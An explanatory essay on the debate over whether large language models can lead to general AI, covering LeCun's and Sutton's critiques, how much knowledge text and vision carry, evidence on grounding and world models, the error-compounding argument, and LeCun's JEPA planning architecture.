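# Are large language models a detour on the way to general AI, and what would be lost without them?

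## What the dispute is about

A large language model is a neural network that learns first to predict the next piece of a text and then, usually, to answer questions, reason and act. Such networks power chatbots like ChatGPT and the software agents that now write code or do tasks on the web, and investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into the industry around them. Some of the field's best-known researchers think this money is being spent on the wrong approach, at least if the goal is a machine with the general abilities of a person. Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for neural networks that underlie much of modern computer vision, called the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in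 which a system tries actions and learns to favour those that bring more reward. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that building language models without a goal is "starting in the wrong place".

Their opponents point out that these models hold much of what people have learned and written down, including how people expect one another to behave. A machine that started from cameras and motors would have to get this knowledge some other way or do without it.

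The dispute is partly about facts and partly about what words mean. "General AI", "detour" and "abandon" are each used to make several different claims, and evidence that would settle one claim is often irrelevant to the others.

### How a language model is made

Developers begin by cutting text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest phase, the network takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could follow. After "She put the kettle", a half-trained network might give "on" a probability of 0.5. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next in the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The program works backwards through the network's layers to find how much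 each adjustable number, or "weight", contributed to the penalty, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

Multiplying the successive probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This is why Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, describe language models as statistical models of long word sequences. The training formula has no term for truth or usefulness. But a network can lower its penalty for poor predictions only by learning whatever makes text predictable, including grammar, facts, and how a person is likely to answer an insult.

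A newly pretrained network has learned to continue text, not to answer questions, so developers fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good replies. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers and the training program makes the kinds that score well more likely. Some scores come from people, and Farrell and colleagues put the number of paid raters in the tens of thousands. Others come from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel observes that a pass-or-fail score carries very little information, perhaps about one bit for an attempt tens of thousands of tokens long. He adds that the method works only because pretraining has supplied a prior, a set of starting tendencies good enough for some attempts to succeed.

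After training, the model's weights stay fixed. When someone uses the model, only its context changes, which includes the conversation so far, any documents, and the notes it has written. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi note that the leading models cost so much to train that companies update them only at long intervals.

A system with fixed weights can still gather and use new information as it works. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules the player has to discover. The agent tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which it can consult after its context window fills up and is restarted. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, and the best version scored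 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Whether this counts as learning is part of the dispute. Sutton wants a system to keep updating its weights with new information throughout its working life, which researchers call continual learning. Patel thinks models already do something like this within their context, and that longer-lasting versions may follow.

The word "language" in "large language model" has become misleading. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM" for large networks that process images, computer code and commands to other software as well as prose. It defines an agentic model as a language model plus a "harness", a program that calls the model in a loop, carries out the actions it outputs and feeds the results back into its context. Some of these models output robot movements. The objection to machines that handle only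 text therefore does not apply to most of what the leading companies were building in 2026, though the objection to making prediction of human-made data the foundation still does.

### What counts as general AI

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. François Chollet, who devised the ARC benchmarks, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it needed. Sutton follows John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.

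LeCun objects to the term "general AI" itself. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), he, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues argue that human intelligence is specialised for the tasks that mattered to our survival, and looks general only because we cannot perceive our blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is superb at chess by human standards but poor compared with a chess program. They propose aiming instead for a system that can adapt until it exceeds people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks outside the human range. They would judge such a system by how fast it learns.

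In December 2025, Hassabis answered an earlier version of this argument by accusing LeCun of confusing general with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough of these. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because Hassabis is describing what an architecture could learn without limits and LeCun what a creature learns within them.

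LeCun's objection also doesn't change the main disagreement, because he still uses human-level intelligence as the standard he expects language models to miss. Most people in the dispute use "general AI" to mean a machine that can do, or quickly learn to do, nearly everything a capable adult can, including things nobody prepared it for. The choice between "do" and "learn" matters because a model with frozen weights that performed most paid work would meet OpenAI's definition but could still do badly on Chollet's.

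### What the critics would build

Two ideas recur in the alternatives to large language models, world models and learning from experience. LeCun defines a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. A machine with a world model can plan by predicting the outcome of each candidate action and picking the action with the best predicted outcome. LeCun would train these models on images, video, audio and other sensor data to predict a compact summary of what happens next instead of every pixel.

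In Sutton's account, an agent learns from experience, which is an unending stream of sensation, action and reward. The agent adjusts its actions to get more reward, and everything it knows is a prediction it can test against what happens next in the stream.

Many of these proposals also involve embodied systems, which are robots or simulated agents that sense their surroundings and act on them. The three ideas are often combined, but they don't have to be. A world model can learn from recorded video without a body, a robot can run on a language model, and a chess program can learn entirely from its own games without a camera.

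### Four meanings of "detour"

The boldest claim is that language models cannot reach general AI, however large they become. LeCun holds this view. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues in effect hold it too, since they argue that scaling will not turn these models into intelligent agents. But "detour" doesn't fit their view well, because they class language models with print, markets and library catalogues, which let people draw on what other people know and are not steps towards an artificial mind.

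A more modest claim is that language models might lead to general AI, but more slowly than some other route. Sutton comes closest to making this claim, though his remark about goals points to a deeper objection. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge and adding scalable learning later isn't necessarily bad in principle, but has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers get attached to the human knowledge and lose to methods that can do without it.

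Others expect language models to end up as one part of a general system. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling, argues in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* that pure language models will fall short unless developers combine neural networks with symbolic methods, that is, explicit rules and structures of the kind found in ordinary programs. Chollet belongs here too, in spite of a much-quoted remark. In a 2024 interview with Patel he called language models "an off-ramp on the path to AGI", yet in the same conversation he gave deep learning a permanent job, as the memory and intuition that steer a search through possible programs. (Systems built on language models have since done very well on his benchmarks: Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with a special test setup.)

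Patel argues that language models are a temporary step that makes the next one possible. He adopts a comparison between pretraining data and fossil fuels. The supply is finite and something better will replace it, but no civilisation could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. He also expects that if language models reach general AI first, the successors they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

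Different results would refute these claims. A language model that met the agreed definition of general AI would refute LeCun and match Patel's prediction, but Sutton could still say that another route would have been faster. If a system that learned only from its own experience later overtook that model, Sutton and Patel could both say the result supported their views. They would still disagree about whether anyone could have built that system before the language model.

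Press reports tend to conflate the claim that today's systems are far from human-level intelligence with the claim that language models are not a path to it. Fortune (2026) presented Hassabis and LeCun as agreeing on the second claim at Davos. But Hassabis's remark that today's systems are "nowhere near" human-level intelligence is about the first, and the second does not follow from it.

### Three things one might abandon

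"Abandoning language models" can mean giving up next-token predictors as the core of AI systems, giving up text as training data, or giving up everything people have made or recorded.

Suppose a woman whose husband died two weeks ago asks a robot to tidy the bedroom. His cardigan hangs over a chair, and his glasses lie on an open book next to three dirty mugs. Usually, tidying would mean washing the cardigan and putting the book back on its shelf. Here, a considerate helper would take away only the mugs and ask about the rest, since the cardigan may still smell of him and washing it would remove the smell for good.

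If the robot's makers give up only the next-token predictor, they lose the networks that already exist and a ready-made way for the robot to take instructions in words and explain why it hesitated. They keep the source of the knowledge, because they can still train a different kind of network on letters, novels and advice to the bereaved. Whether that network would learn as much from them is an empirical question.

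If developers give up text, the robot can still learn from video of people clearing rooms. The video might even show someone picking up a cardigan, holding it for a moment and hanging it back up. But such footage seldom shows the reason for the gesture, and few families film themselves clearing a room. Video usually has a soundtrack that includes speech, so replacing text with video may still give the robot a good deal of language, depending on what the developers do with the speech.

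If they give up all human-made data, the robot has no footage to learn from either, only its own sensors and a reward. It can find out by itself that wool folds and that full mugs spill. It could find out what the cardigan meant only from the woman's reaction after washing it, and it would have only one chance to do so. Sutton could reply that digital systems can copy what they learn, so one robot's mistake could spare every later household the same one. He could also reply that writing about grief describes what mourners usually want, while this woman may want everything gone by the evening; he argues that any system has to learn the peculiarities of particular people on the spot. Even without human-made data, somebody has to decide what the robot's reward is.

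LeCun wants to replace the next-token predictor as the core of the system and make text less central to the training data. He would still use recordings people have made, and he keeps the principle behind the rise of today's language models, which is learning by predicting parts of unlabelled data. Sutton goes furthest towards doing without human data, although he accepts knowledge from people where a system can check it against reward. Patel thinks that a method needing no initial knowledge will probably win in the end, but that the first general AI may well not use it. Marcus and Chollet want to add machinery to neural networks, which does not require giving up next-token prediction, text or human data. If a robot performed worse without language pretraining, that would therefore be evidence for keeping text, but it would not show whether next-token prediction is the best way to learn from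 it.

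## How much of the world text carries

LeCun's best-known argument against language models is that by the age of four, a child has taken in so much data through the eyes that most of what it knows about the world cannot have come from language. His arithmetic is easy to check, but the conclusion is harder to draw from it, because a learner can get very different amounts of knowledge from a byte of video and a byte of text.

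### The child and the internet

LeCun gave one version in March 2024, in the interview behind the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Developers at that time trained their largest models on about 10¹³ tokens. LeCun counts two bytes per token, which makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes, or 170,000 years of reading at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he puts the flow of data through the optic nerves at about 20 megabytes a second. The child's total is then

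16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds/hour × 20,000,000 bytes/second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

which is 58 times the text. The data scientist Tho Le's notes on the argument break down the 20 megabytes: two eyes with a million nerve fibres each, and ten bytes per fibre per second (Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*).

By July 2026, LeCun's estimates no longer gave the child more data than the text. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he told a conference in Paris that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take 400,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has seen about as much. The estimate for text had grown fivefold, but the estimate for the child had changed more, falling to about a tenth of the earlier figure. Over the same waking hours, 10¹⁴ bytes works out at 1.7 megabytes a second, or slightly under one byte a second per optic nerve fibre.

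The lower rate agrees better with measurements. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, showed films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded the signals of single output cells. Depending on its type, a cell sent between 6 and 13 bits a second on average, or about 875,000 bits a second for all of the eye's roughly 100,000 output cells. A human eye has about ten times as many, so two human eyes would send about 2.2 megabytes a second, and a four-year-old would have received 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The true figure is probably lower, because neighbouring cells send some of the same information and this calculation treats them as independent.

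The older figure of 20 megabytes a second is closer to the most the optic nerves could carry. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that one optic nerve carries at most 100 megabits a second, assuming that strong stimuli drive a million fibres at 50 spikes a second and that each spike carries two bits. The limit for both eyes is then 25 megabytes a second.

A tie is less striking than a fifty-fold lead, but LeCun can still say that one small child has seen as much data, in bytes, as everyone has written online. The more serious problem with his comparison is that it measures in bytes.

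### Bytes and what a learner gets from them

Visual information keeps shrinking after it leaves the eye. The review *The restless brain* gives about 10¹⁰ bits a second arriving at the retina, 10⁶ leaving it through the optic nerve, and 10⁴ reaching layer IV of the primary visual cortex, where most of these signals enter. Its figure for the optic nerve is well below that of Koch and colleagues, so none of these numbers is exact. Zheng and Meister estimate that people use only about 10 bits a second in whatever they do. A good typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and a character of English carries only about one bit because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. Someone who memorises a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded takes in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 a second. Most of the other tasks they survey, from card memorisation to the video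 game StarCraft, fall between 5 and 50 bits a second.

The size of the child's data therefore depends enormously on where one measures it:

| Where one measures | Rate | Total over 16,000 waking hours |
|---|---|---|
| Optic nerves, LeCun's 2024 figure | 20 megabytes/s | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes |
| Optic nerves, scaled up from Koch and colleagues | 2.2 megabytes/s | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Entry to the visual cortex, *The restless brain* | 10,000 bits/s | 7 × 10¹⁰ bytes |
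| Behaviour, Zheng and Meister | 10 bits/s | 7 × 10⁷ bytes |

Text shrinks too, though much less. At three-quarters of a word per token, five characters per word and one bit per character, 10¹³ tokens hold about 5 × 10¹² bytes. The child has over 200 times more data than the model if we use the top row of the table, but the model has over 60,000 times more than the child if we use the bottom row.

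The bottom row leaves out much that matters to this dispute. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the figure of 10 bits a second covers only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, and that much of the complexity of behaviour can lie in the body, lower-level nervous control and sensory feedback. Zheng and Meister count which key the typist pressed and treat the force of the keystroke as noise. That is reasonable for a person, but an engineer building a robot hand also has to get the force right, and LeCun complains that text teaches a machine little about such physical details.

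Zheng and Meister also consider whether the brain might learn a great deal from vision without people noticing. They use the example of experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Cats normally see edges at all angles across 180 degrees, but these kittens saw only those within a range of about 40 degrees. By learning that change perfectly, the brain would gain log₂(180/40), or about two bits, of information. They conclude that an animal learns very little from the statistics of what it sees.

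But a lesson can take up much less space than the data needed to learn it. The bias of a coin, to the nearest percentage point, fits into seven bits, yet finding it takes thousands of tosses. Similarly, a child could need a vast amount of video to form a fairly compact understanding of how objects behave. If so, LeCun's figure in bytes measures the data a child takes in, while Zheng and Meister's figure in bits measures what the child learns from it.

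In the 2024 interview, Lex Fridman objected to LeCun that language is already compressed, and that people have packed a lot of wisdom into few bytes. LeCun answered that the environment is much richer than anything language can express, and that we do most physical tasks by imagining results without words. Le's notes contain a further reply, that a self-supervised learner needs the redundancy of video. Redundancy is necessary, because a network can learn to predict the hidden part of a scene only if the visible part contains clues to it. But it isn't sufficient, since an hour of video of a blank wall is almost perfectly redundant and teaches next to nothing after the first second.

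*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the learnable structure in data, separately from both repetition and noise. Epiplexity is, roughly, the information a learner with limited computing power has to store in its model to describe the data as briefly as it can. One simple way to estimate it is to train a network, plot its prediction error over time, and take the area between the curve and its final level. The area is close to zero for randomly shuffled pixels, because the error stays high, and small for a smooth colour gradient, because the error falls almost at once. It is larger for pictures of animals, because the network goes on finding patterns for a long time.

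Finzi and colleagues say their measurements help explain why pretraining on text transfers to more kinds of task than pretraining on images. They also warn that a high score does not guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task. The structure in text may be the wrong kind for driving or folding shirts, for example. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), combined vision and language models trained from scratch needed significantly more data for vision than for language. On that evidence, treating a byte of visual data as equal to a byte of text overstates the value of the visual data.

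### Teenagers, cats and dishwashers

LeCun's second argument doesn't depend on bytes. A 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and a 10-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher the first time someone asks, while models that pass the bar exam can do neither. He also often compares language models with cats. In remarks reported by the Observer in February 2024 and quoted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*, he multiplied a cat's 800 million neurons by 2,000 connections each. That gives 1.6 trillion, close to the 1.76 trillion weights that GPT-4 reportedly had. He argues that if the best models are about the size of a cat's brain and still handle the physical world worse than a cat, they lack something other than size.

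The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in the 1980s, before large language models existed. He observed that it is easy to make computers play chess or solve integrals, but very hard to make them do what any toddler does, such as walk across a room or pick up a toy. In *Mind Children* (1988) he attributed this, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution, since animals have had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning is so recent that we are still bad at it. A skill that feels effortless to us may therefore need far more machinery than one that feels difficult.

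Moravec's explanation complicates the comparison with the teenager, whose 20 hours of practice come after more than 80,000 waking hours of looking, moving and sitting in the passenger seat, and after an inheritance from evolution. LeCun would agree about the earlier hours, since he argues that they gave the teenager a model of the physical world that makes driving easy to add. But some of that preparation was verbal. The teenager can read the rules of the road, and can learn to slow down near a school from an instructor's warning, without first seeing a child run out. As for the inheritance, Zheng and Meister calculate that the whole human genome could hold at most about 0.8 gigabytes, even if every letter affected the brain. That is too little for anything like a recording of our ancestors' experience, but it could be enough for a very good starting design.

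Some evidence also suggests that animals learn less efficiently than they appear to. In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Lee (2021) raised chicks in bare chambers where they saw only one object, and trained image-recognition networks on what a simulated agent saw as it moved around a copy of the chamber built in a video game engine. Both the chicks and the networks learned to recognise the object from new angles. The task is very different from driving, but the result suggests that part of an animal's advantage comes from seeing a steady stream of views of the same few things.

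The examples are also dated. In 2024 LeCun asked why we still had no fully self-driving cars and no domestic robots. By the end of 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, was selling driverless rides in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and in July of that year it had reported passing 100 million miles without a human driver. Its cars work within areas the company has mapped in detail, so they fall short of the "level five" system LeCun mentioned, which could drive anywhere. They also did not learn to drive the way a teenager does, since their makers used laser scanners, years of recorded driving and enormous amounts of simulation.

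Progress has been slower in homes. The robot maker 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid in October 2025, and planned to have a remote human operator guide it through chores it had not yet learned. In January 2026 another company, Figure, showed its robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher by itself. Since a machine can now fill a dishwasher, LeCun's question about the 10-year-old becomes whether a machine can fill one it has never seen, in someone else's kitchen, after being told once.

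Unlike a model watching recorded video, a child can also interfere with what it sees, for example by dropping the spoon again to see whether it still falls. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that current AI models cannot learn as humans do, and propose a system that switches between learning by observation and learning by acting. If they are right, a model that only watched a four-year-old's 10¹⁴ bytes would still miss what the child learns by acting, and the byte count would be the wrong measure even for LeCun's own purposes.

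### What models recover from text

Philosophers have a more radical objection to learning from text, the grounding problem. Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) illustrates it with a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols, never to the things they refer to, such as horses. LeCun is among those who think intelligence needs grounding in some reality, although he allows that a simulated one would do.

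The problem has stronger and weaker forms. Alberts (2020), in *Not cheating on the Turing Test*, argues that satisfying the stronger form in a machine would be problematic in both practice and theory, and asks instead how much of ordinary language use researchers could tie to a robot's perception and action. The weaker question is the useful one for choosing training data because experiments can answer it. For example, a system might know that a horse won't fit in a lift even if it lacks "real" understanding of the word "horse" in some philosophical sense.

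In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can learn human concepts from text alone. They took about 4,400 words that thousands of people had rated on qualities such as how pleasant the thing is, how strongly people experience it by smell, and how much they use their hands or feet with it, and asked language models to rate the same words. The models' ratings were closest to people's on qualities that don't depend on the senses, less close on sensory ones, and least close on those related to movement. LeCun's argument would predict this order. Models that had also trained on images matched people better on the visual qualities. The study tested only word ratings, though, and a model could rate "hammer" perfectly for hand use without knowing how to swing one.

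Other researchers look inside the models with probes, which are simple programs that try to read a fact from a network's internal activity. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) fed a small Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations, and a probe recovered the relation almost perfectly. This is unsurprising, since the sentences state the relation. More interestingly, after they reduced the activity to the few directions in which it varied most, adding the pattern for "above" to the pattern for "left" gave almost exactly the pattern for "diagonally above and to the left", with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means the directions are identical). Adding these patterns to the network's activity also shifted its answers towards the corresponding relation, which suggests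 that the model uses them.

However, the same similarity was only about 0.4 in the network's full activity, so the neat map of space is one part of a much messier whole. The test also covered only fixed positions, not distances or rotation. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) avoids the problem of having the answer in the prompt. They gave Llama-2 models the names of places and found that a linear probe could estimate each place's latitude and longitude. Nobody had shown these models a map, but people had written enough about which towns are near which others for something like a map to form.

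Language models learn where things are more easily than how they work. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) gave four models code for drawing pulley systems and asked for each system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which the pulleys reduce the force needed to lift a weight. The answer was always a whole number from 1 to 5, so picking one at random would be right 20 per cent of the time. The models were right 23 to 26 per cent of the time. Their estimates rose with the number of pulleys and did not depend on irrelevant details such as the thickness of the rope, so they seem to have used the rule of thumb that more pulleys give a greater mechanical advantage.

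Robertson and Wolff then asked the models to choose between a working system and a jumble of the same parts. The models did well, with an F1 score of 0.8 (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). But when the fake was properly strung together and passed no force to the weight, the score fell to 0.46, about what guessing would give. All four date from 2023 and 2024, before models that reason at length became common, so the scores show how earlier text-trained models failed but don't establish a limit on what later ones can do.

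In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether good prediction leads to understanding. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated orbits of planets, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. They then trained it further to output the force acting on a planet and searched for the formula that best fit its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The formula they recovered looked nothing like this, and it changed depending on which solar systems they used. The network had apparently learned tricks for continuing orbits without finding the law that produces them.

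The network in this result had read no text, although people often cite the result against language models. It was trained on what LeCun recommends, observations of a physical system, though he would use a different kind of network and let it learn from actions as well. A language model has read Newton's law thousands of times, with worked examples. It may apply the law badly, but it didn't have to discover it from the paths of planets, which took humanity until 1687. The byte count doesn't reflect how text compresses knowledge, and that compression is most valuable in cases like this.

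Training on text can even improve a model's visual understanding. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes experiments at Meta's AI laboratory that trained models on a fixed 50 billion tokens of visual data and between zero and 200 billion tokens of ordinary text. Every measure of visual understanding rose with each increase in text. But adding image-and-caption data to a fixed amount of text slightly lowered the language scores, which the researchers attribute mostly to captions being unlike normal prose.

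Some of this evidence should be discounted, because the models with more text also had more training overall, and the visual tests pose questions in words, which favours a model that reads well. But the text also made the models better at generating images without any written prompt, which is hard to explain by their skill at reading questions. In the same experiments, models that received images only late in training relied on what they had already learned from language and made less use of their visual parts. This supports LeCun, who in 2024 called attaching vision to a finished language model a hack, though the experiments also give a reason to keep the text.

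### What people born blind know

People who have never seen get none of the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data in LeCun's estimate. If most human knowledge came through the optic nerve, they should know far less than everyone else. A commenter on the forum essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that every comparison between human and machine data should therefore include blind and deafblind people, and should also count the images that the leading models now train on.

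Blind children learn language largely without trouble, although sight may speed it up, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), the report on a contest to train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) estimates that a child hears about 10 million words a year, whereas Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, was trained on 1.4 trillion. That blind children can learn from so little speech and no pictures counts equally against the idea that vision is the indispensable source of knowledge and the idea that a learner needs an internet's worth of text.

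Colour is a good test of what language can carry, because it can't be felt or heard. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues (2021) found that people born blind were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but had acquired much the same understanding of how colour works. Both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to share a colour, but not two cars, and they gave similar explanations. Their judgements and explanations were also similar for invented objects that nobody could have described to them.

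An earlier study complicates the idea that they had simply remembered what sighted people told them. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people born blind, and sighted people for comparison, to sort and order animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups largely agreed on everything except colour. Yet sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they learned mainly from descriptions. Their mistakes suggest that they instead worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For example, they gave bats the texture of mammals and the shape of birds.

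So these people got much of their knowledge of appearance from language indirectly, by learning categories and causes from which they could infer the rest. This is encouraging for models that learn from text, because far more can be inferred from text than it states. A language model also has an advantage over a blind person in learning arbitrary facts, because it will have read that bananas are yellow more often than anyone would say it aloud.

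Further studies of blindness can't settle how much a model can learn from text alone, because blind people also learn through touch and movement. A blind person who works out the shape of a bat has held a cup, climbed stairs and felt the edges of a table, and knows from experience what a shape is. Even deafblind people learn their first words through touch. Xu and colleagues found that text-trained models differed most from people on movement and touch. No group of people has grown up with language but without a body, so human studies can't show how much of that gap words could close.

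## Predicting consequences and planning

LeCun's other main argument is about how a language model generates text, regardless of its training data. The model picks each token based on the text before it, so a wrong token stays in the text and everything later builds on it. LeCun concludes that long answers are bound to go wrong. Instead, he wants a machine that predicts the results of several possible actions before choosing one.

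### How errors add up

Suppose that each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, that these chances are independent, and that an answer never finds its way back. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01, the probability is 0.37 after 100 tokens and about 0.00004 after 1,000. Training that halves e only doubles the length an answer can reach before the probability falls to the same level. LeCun presented the formula at a New York University seminar, and the slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* includes the condition "assuming independence of errors". He granted in his 2024 interview with Fridman that this is a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

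The assumption that errors are permanent matters even more. If the model, or a program it works with, repairs 99 of every 100 errors, the chance of a lasting error falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 per step, and a 1,000-step task succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) therefore accepts the algebra and asks whether it describes the systems people run, which often include a program that checks the model's work.

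Experiments on whether errors are independent have given mixed results. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that an answer's correctness depends on a small number of decisive tokens, while the rest are easy or don't matter. If 20 tokens in an answer of 1,000 are decisive and the model has a 1 per cent chance of getting each one wrong, the answer will be correct 82 per cent of the time. They also found that a model's mistakes on these tokens tend to differ from one attempt to the next, which is why taking the majority answer from several attempts works so well.

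But errors can also add up faster than the formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found this on long repetitive tasks, where a mistake in one position made mistakes elsewhere more likely. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied similar tasks, such as long arithmetic. They attribute the mistakes to attention, the mechanism by which a network picks out the relevant earlier tokens, where small inaccuracies accumulate until the model produces a wrong token. Their formula, with only two adjustable numbers, closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on most of the tasks, and they lowered the error rate by changing the prompt. So when a model works through a very long sum without checking it, errors build up roughly as LeCun says, and sometimes faster.

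Whether models can recover from errors depends partly on their training. A commenter on the forum essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* defends LeCun with an example from chess. A model makes a kind of blunder that chess books don't contain, plays on as if the move were sound, and drifts further from its training data. To learn to recover, it would need many examples of its own mistakes followed by corrections. Reinforcement learning now supplies something close to this, because it rewards answers the model itself produced, including some in which the model caught an error partway through. Another commenter points out that models more often reach the right answer when they write out their intermediate steps first, even though the formula implies that the longer text should be worse.

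Long tasks are a harder test. Patel described reinforcement learning attempts that run to tens of thousands of tokens. For a 30,000-token answer to have a 50% chance of being correct, the formula requires an error rate below one in 43,000. With an error rate of 0.01, even a 10,000-token answer would have a chance of about 10⁻⁴⁴, so no practical number of retries would help. Yet agents built on language models now finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day, and models have written long mathematical proofs that pass proof-checking programs, which reject any proof with a false step. Uncorrected errors must therefore be very rare in such work, and the formula can't show that language models are unable to do long tasks.

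LeCun can still reply that much of the repair comes from outside the model. For example, a compiler reports that a program won't run, and a proof checker rejects a bad line. Many tasks have no such checker, and some mistakes can't be undone. A robot that drops a glass can notice its error immediately and still be unable to repair it. His case for predicting consequences before acting is strongest in such situations, and it doesn't depend on the formula.

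### Encoder, predictor, planner

In 1943, before computers could test the idea, the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the mind carries a small model of reality and of its own possible actions, which lets us try out alternatives before anything happens. LeCun published his version in 2022 and called its central part a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for an input such as a picture.

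The first component is an encoder, a neural network that turns what a camera sees into an abstract state, in the form of such a list. A predictor takes the state and a possible action, and computes the state that would follow. It can take its own output as the next input and so look several actions ahead. Finally, a planner runs different actions through the predictor and searches for those with the lowest cost. In the robot experiments so far, a person supplies a photograph of the finished task, and the encoder turns this into a goal state, g. With z as the present state and P as the predictor, the cost of a series of actions is

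cost(a₁, …, aₖ) = ‖P(z; a₁, …, aₖ) − g‖₁

The bars mean the program adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. Nothing in this formula represents what people would object to, so human norms would have to come from somewhere else.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, built at Meta by a team that included LeCun. In one test, the planner drew 800 random actions, kept those whose predicted results came closest to the goal, drew a new batch similar to them, and did this ten times. The robot then carried out the chosen action, the camera took another picture, and planning began again.

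LeCun favors predicting abstract states because, he argues, next-token prediction doesn't carry over to the physical world. A language model can give a probability to every token because its vocabulary is finite. Nobody can do the same for every possible next second of video, because there is "basically an infinite list of possibilities," as LeCun put it in a debate reported by The Decoder. Much of the detail in those possibilities is also useless. Assran and colleagues give the example of a field of grass, where a network that predicts pixels has to predict the exact position of every blade. A JEPA compares its prediction with an abstract state, so the encoder can leave such detail out.

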